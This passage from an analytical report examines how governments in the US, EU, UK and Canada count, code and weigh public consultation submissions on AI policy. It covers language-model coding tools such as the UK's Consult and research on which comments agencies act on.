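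| IAPP | 755 from organisations | Recurring themes, without totals | AI education, data centres and energy, public-private cooperation, copyright guidance, a privacy law, limits on high-risk uses |

Counting submissions by topic would produce a fourth answer. IFP found that about 95% of the individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, often AI's effects on artists. These make up nearly nine in ten of all submissions, yet copyright is only part of one of IFP's 20 topics.

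The choice of unit causes much of this. An illustrator who wrote two sentences about stolen artwork counts once in the Harvard data, if the model kept the comment, and not at all in the other two. A company that sent a long paper with 30 recommendations counts once in the Harvard data and 30 times in IFP's. The IFP method suits its purpose, since someone looking for workable policies has little use for thousands of similar complaints. But its title is about what America thinks, and its topic counts leave out 93% of the submissions. Harvard's claim to offer "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" is also wrong, because the people who wrote in were self-selected.

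### What the AI Office heard about definitions and bans

The Commission's AI Office consulted in late 2024 on guidelines for two parts of the AI Act, the definition of an AI system and the list of prohibited practices. It hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, to analyse the replies. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) covers 88 questions, 21 of them about the respondents.

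Industry organisations and companies that provide or use AI systems made up 47.2% of respondents. Citizens made up 5.74%, or about 22 of the roughly 380 respondents that the report's other figures imply. CEPS concludes that the consultation may not fully represent the people whom AI systems affect most. That is fair, but it matters less because this was a targeted consultation on technical wording, and the Commission does not treat even its public consultations as representative.

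A bigger problem is that CEPS reports the results for all respondents together, so a reader can't tell whether companies and civil society groups differed, which is the comparison that is essential under Tool #54. Respondents rated how much each of seven elements of the definition needed clarifying, on a scale from 1 to 10. The phrase "a machine-based system" got the lowest rating from 125 respondents, and the part about how a system "infers" its outputs got the highest from 142.

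Ratings of this kind also show how many people wanted clarification, but not how they wanted the text to change. In the written answers, many respondents feared that the definition would catch ordinary software, such as rule-based programs and logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They wanted a narrower definition. Others feared that developers would relabel AI systems as traditional software to escape the law, and wanted a definition that would prevent this. CEPS accurately reports a "strong consensus" on the need for clearer definitions, but that summary combines two opposed demands.

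CEPS describes the written answers with words such as "many" and "several", and its report has no chapter on how it sorted them. The report also mixes CEPS's own advice with the respondents' demands. In one passage, CEPS recommends a complexity threshold, so that only models with significant complexity and learning ability would count as AI, but it does not make clear whether any respondent asked for this.

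The CEPS analysis appeared in May 2025, too late for anyone outside the Commission to use it while the guidelines were being drafted. The consultation had closed on 11 December 2024, and the Commission issued both sets of guidelines in early February 2025. Officials may have seen the analysis before it was published. CEPS urges the AI Office to "prioritise developing detailed guidelines", which suggests that CEPS did much of the work before February. Officials could also read the replies themselves.

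When the guidelines appeared, respondents had no published analysis to check them against. Even in April, Lanamäki (2025, *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*), writing from the University of Oulu, had to formally request access to the submissions from industry organisations and academics. The Commission extended its deadline for replying once, then granted the request.

### Language models as coders

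The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the civil service, developed a program called Consult to reduce the work of sorting responses. Consult uses topic modelling, a statistical method for finding recurring subjects in texts, to propose themes for each question. The policy team edits and approves the themes. A language model then assigns one or more of them to each response, and people can check the result.

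The evaluators measure agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the human reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the tool assigns themes A and B and the reviewer settles on A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two thirds, and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average the scores over all responses, and an F1 of 1 means perfect agreement.

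Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The average F1 was 0.76, and reviewers left the tool's labels unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier test, two human reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other. On four of the six questions, the human corrections moved themes by less than one place on average in the rankings. On one question, however, they reversed the top two themes. The tool had counted 318 mentions of theme A and 277 of theme B, and the corrected counts were 250 and 329. The evaluators describe the top three as unchanged, but although the themes were the same, their order was different.

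The tool was much worse at flagging points missing from its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, and some were for negative responses that fit nowhere else, but many marked a point the list had missed. Reviewers later noticed that Consult had included most of these points in a longer list of themes before shortening it. The tool could therefore pick up an unexpected demand at first and then lose it when it cut the list to a usable length.

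Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger test in August 2025, on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits. The test involved 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. The F1 score between Consult and a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The evaluators conclude that reviewers agreed with the tool more than with each other.

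That comparison favours the tool because the reviewers started with the themes that Consult had already ticked and changed them where necessary. Suppose Consult ticks A and B, one reviewer adds C, and another adds D. Each reviewer's final answer scores 0.8 against the tool's, but the two reviewers score only 0.67 against each other because their answers differ by both additions. The tool scores higher even though both reviewers found its answer incomplete. Reviewers also spent a median of 19 seconds on each response, which is enough to catch an obvious mistake but perhaps not to question a debatable label.

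The annex gives more reason for caution. Consult also coded replies from a campaign website. When two people reviewed the same replies, they scored about 0.48 against each other, and the tool scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them. In a second round with one reviewer per reply, the tool's score rose to about 0.86. The evaluators call the results encouraging. The theme list may have improved between the rounds, or the later reviewers may have accepted more of the tool's choices. A test in which reviewers label the replies without seeing those choices would show which explanation is right.

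A third comparison has a similar weakness. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water sector in about two hours for around £240, according to Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money*. It agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable because the tool could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

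These results still support using Consult to find the most common themes, since manual coding is slow and people also disagree a good deal, but they don't support relying on it alone. In *Consult*, the science and technology ministry (DSIT) describes the output as a first stage and expects analysts to look further where a theme is ambiguous. The Department for Transport built a separate tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. Consult has a waiting list, and the government plans to offer it to all departments in 2027, according to its sign-up notice, *Consult* (2026).

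### Topics are easier to find than positions

*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researchers in Utrecht and Maastricht designed to make every result easy to trace. They applied it to 4,322 replies to the Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act. A language model read each text, named its topics and copied out supporting passages, producing 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations. Software then compared the quotations with the original texts and found a match for 99.1% of them, all but about 190.

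The system also found demands that a fixed list would have missed, such as complaints that payment companies were censoring legal purchases. The model could use any of seven topics that the researchers had taken from the Commission's plans, or create new ones. It created 1,458, many of them nearly identical, and the researchers merged these into 224.

The 99.1% means that the model rarely made up a quotation. It does not measure whether the quotation fits the label or what the respondent wanted. A parent who demands online age checks and a privacy group that opposes them would both appear under "Age Verification", each with an accurate quotation. Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic check of the topics to future work.

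To record a position, a coder has to identify what the writer wants, who should do it, and on what conditions. A topic label leaves out much of this, as four comments from the invented consultation on training data show.

| Invented comment | Topic | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist wants the title of every book a developer used | Transparency of training data | Full public list |
| A start-up wants developers to publish one page on their sources | Transparency of training data | Public summary, no list |
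| A large developer offers to show its list to the regulator | Transparency of training data | Confidential disclosure |
| A trade association "strongly supports transparency" and wants companies to decide what to publish | Transparency of training data | No legal duty |

A topic count shows four respondents who care about transparency. An analysis of tone might rate the trade association as the most favourable, although its demand is furthest from the novelist's. The coder has to read past the opening sentence and know the policy well enough to see that the four demands need different rules.

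The Harvard study gives a rough measure of how much harder it is to label an institution's worldview than its type. Before choosing a model for the full set, Carvão and colleagues compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on its worldview about 85% of the time. The name at the top of a letter often shows the type of institution, but identifying its worldview requires interpretation. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The agreement rates also don't measure accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake.

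IFP came closer to recording positions because it extracted specific recommendations and noted which office each one was for. About 12% of them concerned the Commerce Department. But its topic totals combine opposing demands. The 194 recommendations on export controls include calls for both new restrictions on chips and easier licences for trusted partners. IFP says most favoured stronger or more effective controls, but gives no count for either side.

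### How a summary loses disagreement

Canada used several language models to code an AI consultation and then published enough material for outsiders to check the summary. In October 2025, the ministry Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy, and more than 11,300 people sent over 64,600 responses. According to *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), ISED looked for common themes using a commercial survey program and its own system, which combined models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People then validated and refined the results. In the French edition, *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d’IA* (2026), ISED calls the reports complete and impartial and says they were ready months earlier than with traditional methods.

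The summary gives figures for who replied but not for what they wanted. On supporting Canadian companies, it reports that respondents wanted help with growth and public contracts, but also that many warned of an AI bubble and preferred education and social safety nets to a race for global dominance. The minister has to choose between the two policies, and the summary does not show which had more support or how many respondents wanted both.

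For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the technology news site BetaKit searched the responses for words connected with several themes. Terms about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and terms about harms in 34.6%, which is good evidence that both subjects came up often. BetaKit concludes that Canadians are as concerned about harms as they are excited about benefits, but word counts are weak evidence of how people felt. The list of harm terms included "privacy", so a company that wanted looser privacy rules would have counted as worried about harm.

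The clearest case of lost disagreement is ISED's summary of 32 papers by members of an expert task force that the minister appointed. ISED used the same method to summarise these papers, and Geist (2026) argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the summary consistently softened the experts' views. The experts agreed that people must trust AI before they will adopt it, but they disagreed about regulation. Some wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The official summary presents trust as a goal that everyone shares. Some experts also thought that government grants had shielded companies from competition and that public contracts would work better. According to Geist, the summary does not engage with that argument.

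Geist compared the official text with summaries from ChatGPT and Perplexity, so some of the differences may come from the tools. His criticism is still persuasive because it matches the CEPS report, where two opposed fears about the AI Act's definition became a shared wish for clarity. Writers who look for what respondents have in common will usually find a general aim, such as trust or clarity, that few people oppose. The models may not be the main cause, since a civil servant told to write something short and balanced could easily have produced the same text.

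The Commission instructs officials to keep the first factual summary to five pages and the synopsis report to between ten and fifteen, which leaves little room for detail. But officials must also compare the main groups and point out contradictions in the synopsis report, and they should be open about minority and dissenting views in the explanatory memorandum to a proposed law. They can do this only if the coding recorded who held each view and which side they were on.

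In Canada, outsiders can still try to recover that information because ISED published the raw responses and the expert papers. Scassa welcomes this in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* as a step towards transparency. The ministry said its system had put at least 90% of responses in the right category, but it did not explain how it measured this or release the prompts it had given the models. When BetaKit asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, a spokesperson pointed to the summary and the data file.

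## Which submissions carry weight?

The Canadian ministry probably had no weights to disclose. Consulting bodies rarely publish weights, and the European Commission advises its officials against calculating them. Officials still give some submissions more influence than others, mostly through decisions that look administrative.

Screening is the bluntest of these decisions, because a reply that officials set aside as "non-substantive" gets a weight of zero. Reporting by group has a subtler effect. The invented consultation on training data gave separate results for the 120 charities, academics and public authorities, the 240 businesses, and the 400 campaign supporters. A minister who pays equal attention to each result in effect gives one charity's reply the same weight as two business replies, or more than three from campaign supporters. Nobody chose those ratios, which follow from the size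 of the groups. Reporting the campaign separately also lets the minister dismiss all 400 replies as the work of a single union.

Officials also prefer some kinds of argument. An American agency writing a binding rule must answer significant comments, so it has to look for objections that could lose it a lawsuit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

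### How 13,698 comments became 2,664

Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington studied who supplies American officials with evidence about AI. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish official notices, for terms such as "large language model" and got 208 results. A docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for views. The researchers kept 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. These dockets came from ten agencies and contained 13,698 comments, most of which the researchers then removed.

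| Step | Comments removed | Comments left |
|---|---|---|
| All comments in the 40 dockets | | 13,698 |
| Drop anything shorter than two pages | 10,452 | 3,246 |
| Drop files without readable text, extra attachments and duplicates | 582 | 2,664 |

The length rule accounted for nearly all the comments that were excluded. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the comments it removed, and the other 2,125 averaged 184 words. Most of these individuals were probably commenting on the AI Action Plan. The remaining comments all came from 26 dockets, so the results don't cover the other 14.

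These rules suit a study of citations, since short letters seldom contain any, but they would be a poor way to find out what people want. The first step would have removed the request to "bring some data centers to Utah."

Removing duplicates can also discard information. Tran and colleagues print two almost word-for-word identical letters objecting to the copyright exemptions OpenAI and Google wanted, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small animation business. The researchers treat such differences as non-substantive, but an official studying the effect on small businesses would want to know that an owner had signed one of the letters.

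### Who cites the most evidence

The researchers used a language model to extract citations from the remaining comments. Checked against 101 hand-marked comments, it had F1 scores for citations between 0.81 and 0.86. They then estimated how many citations each type of commenter would supply in comments of the same length, allowing for differences between dockets and organisations. The last column is based on a typical business comment of average length, which had about four citations.

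| Type of commenter | Citations compared with business | Expected citations at average length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. Businesses mostly cited websites. The sample includes only the few individuals who wrote at least two pages, so the average person who writes to an agency probably cites even less.

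The comparison at equal length does not show who gives officials the most evidence in total. By the same estimates, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a company that writes twice as much as a university would cite about as many sources.

Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's papers or web pages at least once, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55%). These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no type of commenter was reliably more likely than another to cite itself.

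### Do companies capture agencies with information?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner coined the term "information capture" for when regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of complex technical material. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone work this way, since businesses cited less than most other groups and did not cite more research.

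That is good evidence against one version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm AI officials with published studies. It is much weaker evidence where only a company has the information. If a developer tells officials what a safety test would cost, or how its model behaves with the safeguards off, there may be no source to cite. This gives the developer an advantage because officials can't easily check the statement.

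The method also misses some of what companies submit. The researchers removed appended reports, which are one way to overwhelm an agency, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. They counted trade associations separately from businesses, but an association that cites more legal and government sources often speaks for the same firms. Comments are only one channel of influence, and Tran and colleagues think that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They could not measure whether the citations affected any decision.

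Their interpretation goes further than these results allow. They call civil society organisations "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of policies that officials consider, because these groups cited many types of source. But a charity can cite research, laws and news articles that all support the same policy, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources. They also write that businesses most often refer to their own research, but in the paper's figures businesses had produced 15.6% of the research works they cited, while universities had produced 40.3% of theirs. Businesses did rely more on unreviewed papers when they cited themselves (64%, against 38.5% for universities), but that rests on only 117 self-citations.

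Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) provide better support for Wagner in *DOCKET*. They collected 42.3 million comments from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to identify each comment's main concern. Industry focused on costs and other economic effects (63%), and law firms on legal authority (67%). Individuals spread their comments over the environment (35%), health (20%), fairness (12%) and many other subjects.

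A presidential order requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and courts can strike down a rule that lacks legal authority. Industry and law firms therefore concentrate on subjects that officials cannot ignore. Spangher and colleagues say that their data confirm Wagner's theory, but these percentages show only what each group argues, not whose arguments the agencies accept.

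### How often agencies act on comments

Research on that question mostly concerns binding rules, so it applies only by analogy to requests for information such as the one on the Action Plan. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro (2013) studied 12 rules that agencies completed between 2008 and 2011, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million a year. Two assistants read the agencies' published explanations and recorded 708 issues that commenters raised.

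Agencies agreed with commenters on 42% of the issues and made changes on about 38%. In 9% of the cases where they agreed, they changed nothing, usually because the proposal already covered the point or the law did not allow the change. Shapiro incorrectly describes the 42% as the share on which agencies made changes.

| What commenters asked for or argued | Agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Clarify the wording | 54% |
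| Make the rule less strict | 41% |
| Make the rule stricter | 35% |
| Economic argument | 29% |
| The agency lacks legal authority | 14% |

The last two rows overlap with the others, because a commenter could use an economic or legal argument to ask for either a stricter or a looser rule. Shapiro had expected legal arguments to do best, since agencies fear losing in court. Agencies did answer them at length, averaging 552 words when they disagreed, compared with 207 for other issues. But an agency has usually considered its legal authority before it proposes a rule, and a commenter who attacks that authority may only be preparing a lawsuit. The data also cover only finished rules, so they would miss any case in which an agency was persuaded that it had no authority and withdrew the proposal.

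Shapiro found that agencies gave longer answers to issues raised by several commenters than to issues raised by one, but were no more likely to agree with them. This is weak evidence about mass comments, because Shapiro left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each as too burdensome to code. Still, people often have this kind of evidence in mind when they say that numbers don't matter.

Shapiro suggests that agencies may also propose more than they want so they can appear responsive later. If so, some of the 42% would be concessions they had planned from the start.

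A citation from the agency is an even weaker sign that a comment succeeded. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 for *Hearing, Not Heeding*, published in the Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory (2026), using text analysis to separate changes in the binding provisions from changes in the explanation that precedes them. In about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies systematically cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

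So a long list of company names in an agency's footnotes may mean only that the agency expected those companies to sue. At most, the remaining third of citations reflect the influence of the cited comments, because an agency may have made a change for some other reason. NTIA did not face the same legal pressure when it cited submissions in its report on open-weight models, but readers should still compare each citation with the recommendation beside it.

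Spangher and colleagues measured agreement on a much larger scale. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Full and partial agreement come to 36%, close to Love's third and to the roughly 38% of Shapiro's issues that led to changes. The similarity is partly coincidental, since one study counted responses, another citations and another issues. All three leave out the comments that agencies never discussed. Spangher and colleagues could match only about 18% of comments to any response. When they counted near-identical comments as one, the share rose to between 27% and 87%, depending on the agency.

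Most of the changes an agency makes can also have little to do with comments. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke 29 EPA rules into 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and found that commenters addressed only 684 of them. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Among obligations within the same rule, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the overall gap may arise because heavily discussed rules change more. The EPA revised obligations at similar rates whether commenters supported or opposed them.

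Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises before the agency responds, when people with different resources try to work out which obligation affects them and how to contest it. That is plausible, but they did not measure commenters' resources, and they had to guess from comment titles whether an organisation or an individual had written each one. With a stricter rule for guessing, organisations were the majority of commenters on only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations, too few to compare.

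### What pressure campaigns achieve

Most of these studies leave out mass-comment campaigns or count all copies of a letter as one. Tran and colleagues justify excluding campaigns by citing earlier work in which mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules. In that work, Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules. The EPA was more likely to refer to detailed comments from interest groups than to form letters, and several types of changes to the rules matched the detailed comments more closely.

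Judge-Lord, in *Policy Influence*, objects that this compares two halves of the same effort. An environmental group's lawyers may send a long technical comment while its digital team collects thousands of signatures on a short letter. The signatures are meant to add political force to the lawyers' comment, so a researcher should ask whether the whole coalition got what it wanted. Judge-Lord therefore used text analysis to help group organisations into coalitions, then hand-coded whether each coalition had succeeded on a random sample of rules.

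Campaigns still showed little direct effect, though there was some evidence of an indirect one. Members of Congress were more likely to intervene in a rule when groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more members of Congress on their side were more successful. But those members disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns, so a campaign can draw in politicians who help its opponents.

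The lack of a direct effect may be misleading, because groups choose when to campaign. If they campaign mainly when they expect to lose, a campaign that raised their chances from poor to moderate would still appear to have no effect. Judge-Lord acknowledges that how likely groups think they are to succeed may affect whether they campaign.

The evidence on politicians is mixed too. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The agency was no more responsive to committee chairs or majority-party members than to other members, but it was more responsive to higher-quality comments. However, Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited a comment, and Love's results show that agencies often cite comments without acting on them.

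### Counting heads or weighing reasons

Some people defend giving mass comments little weight because consultations exist to gather reasons. Judge-Lord quotes supporters of this view, who describe mass comments as "effectively, votes rather than informational or analytical contributions". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, told campaigners that a rough count of individuals for and against a rule might show public interest in a topic, but that it had to decide on "the facts and the law in the rulemaking record as a whole".

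There are good reasons to judge submissions by their content rather than their number. A single respondent can know something that defeats a proposal, as the smoked whitefish case showed. Counting replies would also reward whichever organiser had the longest mailing list, and an agency would have to treat 10,000 copies of a mistaken claim as better evidence than one correction.

Critics reply that officials do not weigh all reasons equally. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, distinguish expert argument, bargaining between interests, and accounts of how a policy affects a particular community. Companies and large public interest groups are good at the first two, while most individuals can offer only the third. Courts generally fault agencies for ignoring expert argument or competing interests, and officials have much less incentive to consider community accounts. Holm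 and Goodwin work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, but they criticize the influence of national advocacy groups as well as industry. The law review article *Good Cause for Goodness’ Sake* makes a similar complaint and blames requirements that have grown far beyond the text of the Administrative Procedure Act.

Judge-Lord's findings fit the critics' account. In *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a study of 182 hand-coded rulemakings, tribal governments and community groups from places directly exposed to environmental harm were among the least likely to get what they asked for. These groups may also have asked for more than others did, so the result does not prove that officials undervalued their arguments.

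Mendelson (2012) notes in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* that people defend notice and comment as a way to make agency decisions democratic. According to Spangher and colleagues, Mendelson thinks officials should take individuals' comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference, even though their scattered concerns are harder to deal with systematically. An agency that relies on public participation to justify its authority can't easily dismiss what most participants say.

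How much weight a submission should carry depends largely on what officials are trying to decide. If the question is whether developers can run a particular safety test in a month, one engineer's evidence should outweigh a thousand signatures. Whether artists should be able to refuse to let companies train AI on their work is partly a question of values, so it matters how many people care and how strongly. Consultations measure this badly, and a survey would do better.

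The principle of weighing reasons supports counting a repeated argument once, but it does not support dropping an argument because it is short, has no citations or comes from someone without a lawyer. "They trained on my drawings without asking me" is the same reason in a short letter as in a 40-page submission. Officials who follow this principle should read short letters for points that the long submissions missed, and report those points beside the technical ones.

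Holm and Goodwin want agencies to offer the public technical help, make more room for community experience and look beyond written comments. Language models could provide some of the technical help cheaply. To test this, Spangher and colleagues asked five models to comment on proposals from 558 dockets and compared the results with what people had written. About 65% to 80% of the stylistic features of the models' comments matched those of human comments, but only 18% to 30% of their claims did.

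The models also made different kinds of argument than people did. In GPT-5 mini's comments, 0.8% of claims drew on personal experience and 60% were about procedure, compared with 5.8% and 16% of human claims. The newest model in the test, GPT-5, is more than a year old, so current models may do better. But an illustrator who asks a model to write a comment and adds nothing about lost commissions will probably send officials a competent letter that lacks the facts only the illustrator knows.

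## What happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing?

Thousands of illustrators, writers and musicians have asked governments to stop AI companies from training on their work without permission. The companies have asked the same governments for easier access to that work. Both sides made their case in the consultation on the American AI Action Plan, in a British consultation on copyright law, and in a European call for evidence that closed in June 2026. The White House left copyright out of its plan, and the British government dropped the policy it had said it preferred. The European call involved the same dispute but hardly any members of the public took part, so it is a useful comparison.

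### The American plan

Individuals sent more than nine in ten of the submissions on the Action Plan, and nearly all of them raised copyright. The IAPP set these aside and compared the plan with the 755 submissions from organisations. It found that the White House took up three common demands: AI education and retraining, more data centres and a stronger energy grid, and closer cooperation between government, companies and universities. On data centres, the White House went further than respondents had asked, promising faster permits and fewer environmental rules.

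Many organisations also wanted NIST to continue its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The White House kept the framework and gave NIST a large role, but ordered a revision to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An organisation that had asked the government to keep the framework could call this a win or a loss.

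The IAPP also lists measures that came mainly from the administration. Few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority, but the White House made it a top priority and issued an executive order on it alongside the plan. The White House also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under the previous president. The funding measure probably doesn't belong on this list, because Just Security names federal preemption of state AI laws among the core themes of the submissions.

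The White House plan leaves out demands from organisations as well as individuals. Organisations commonly asked for guidance on copyright, a national privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, and the plan includes none of these.

The IAPP suggests that the White House was avoiding fights over legislation. That is a fair explanation for privacy, since only Congress can pass a national privacy law, but it works less well for copyright. The White House had no law that would override state AI rules either, yet it put pressure on the states through federal funding. In the speech announcing the plan, President Trump also argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation.

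The omission leaves the question to American judges. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more than 70 copyright cases involving AI have reportedly begun in the United States. OpenAI did not get the protection for training that it had requested. The plan contains no new exemptions, so artists who wrote only to oppose them got what they wanted, but this does not show that anyone read their letters.

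*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling and word frequencies to compare the plan with submissions from different groups. Individuals worried about what AI would do to people's lives, while other groups wrote more about how to develop it. The plan mostly matched the private sector's topics of security, policies and development.

This is good evidence of what the White House chose to discuss, but weaker evidence of who persuaded it. The White House had framed its question around its own priorities, so companies and officials would have raised many of the same topics even if officials had read none of the submissions. A shared topic also doesn't mean that a company got its way. Copyright was a private-sector concern too, but neither the developers nor the publishers got a recommendation on it.

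### The British consultation

In Britain, copying works for data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) without the owner's permission is legal only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model there therefore generally needs licences for the works it copies. The government consulted on whether to change this rule between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025 and received 11,520 submissions, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email.

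The UK government has published two sets of results from its consultation on copyright and AI. The *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) counts only responses submitted through the online form. For the 2026 report, officials also tried to record the preferences of people who had sent emails.

| Option | Online form only | With emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
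| 1. Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Allow data mining for any purpose | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3. Allow data mining unless the rights holder opts out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |

People who sent emails seem to have been much more divided. If both columns are shares of all submissions, roughly three in ten emails supported option 1, about as many supported option 0, and most of the rest stated no preference. Options 0 and 1 are also fairly close, because many supporters of option 1 were content with the law itself and wanted the government to make it easier to enforce, mainly by requiring developers to disclose what they had trained on.

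Campaigns produced a good part of the majority. More than 3,000 submissions, which the government describes as just under a third, repeated or built on templates that organisations and individuals had circulated. Officials counted each of these submissions individually, whereas under the European Commission's toolbox they would have reported the campaigns separately. But even if 3,800 submissions came from templates and all of them chose option 1, that option would still have had about 72% without them.

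The government had promised that people would read every submission without using AI, so about 80 officials did the work that Consult was built to speed up. They coded the themes and the positive or negative sentiment in each answer, and recorded which views appeared together. For example, people who supported licensing often supported transparency too.

Ministers wrote that the 88% partly reflected the large response from creators, and reported that most technology companies favoured option 2 or option 3. They did not treat the figure as a measure of public opinion, which was reasonable because the respondents were self-selected.

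Option 3 also had few enthusiastic supporters among developers. The question asked for a preferred option, which puts any compromise at a disadvantage, because a company that wanted option 2 but would accept option 3 would not be counted as supporting option 3. The trade association techUK said some of its members saw option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary", and Google supported a modified version. But OpenAI and Anthropic argued for option 2, and several developers of large models thought option 3 would have little effect in practice.

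Developers expected so many rights holders to opt out that the exception would give them too little to train on. But creators expected opting out to be so difficult, especially for people working alone, that developers would use almost everything. The government concluded that it could not forecast how many works would remain available.

The UK government also couldn't show that the change would attract investment, because companies can choose where to train their models. Its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives only illustrative costs and benefits for each option. On 18 March 2026, ministers announced that they no longer preferred option 3, citing the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence, and the pace of change in AI and in other countries' laws.

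### What the British majority got

Respondents had blocked a change, but the 81% who chose option 1 did not get it. Most respondents wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data, and the creative industries wanted this to be a legal duty. Technology companies wanted high-level commitments led by industry. The government proposed to develop "best practice" with industry and experts, and said this would inform any future legislation. That is much closer to what the companies had asked for. The government also decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now. The result is very similar to option 0, which only 10% had chosen.

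Keeping the law also protects creators less than it might seem. Large AI companies told the government they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. Several rights holders wanted British law to cover models trained abroad and sold in Britain. The government declined because developers might withdraw their products, and it left the matter to the courts.

The leading case is between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained copies of the works. There was no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains.

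On one smaller question, the government did side with the majority. Since 1988 British law has protected works that a computer generates without a human author. Most people who answered that question wanted to remove the protection for works made solely by AI, and the government now proposes to do so. It had found no evidence that the protection was still useful, and the issue had not set one large industry against another.

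Some respondents proposed policies outside the four options. The most popular was a narrower exception for particular uses such as scientific research. The government outlined how this might work but did not commit to it. Fewer respondents suggested a levy on AI companies to pay creators. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), likened the whole report to kicking the can down the road.

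Little has happened since. In August 2026 the government replied to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had more than 10,000 signatures and asked for a statutory duty to disclose training data. The government said it would look at best practice on transparency as part of the review it announced in March of creators' control over their work.

By October it was unclear even which minister was responsible. In a House of Commons letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee that oversees culture and media policy, asked who led on the subject after a reorganisation of government. She also asked when ministers would open a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face), which they had planned for the summer, and whether an interim report on labelling AI content would still appear in the autumn. At the end of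 2026, ministers have neither a preferred option nor a date for choosing one.

### The European call for evidence

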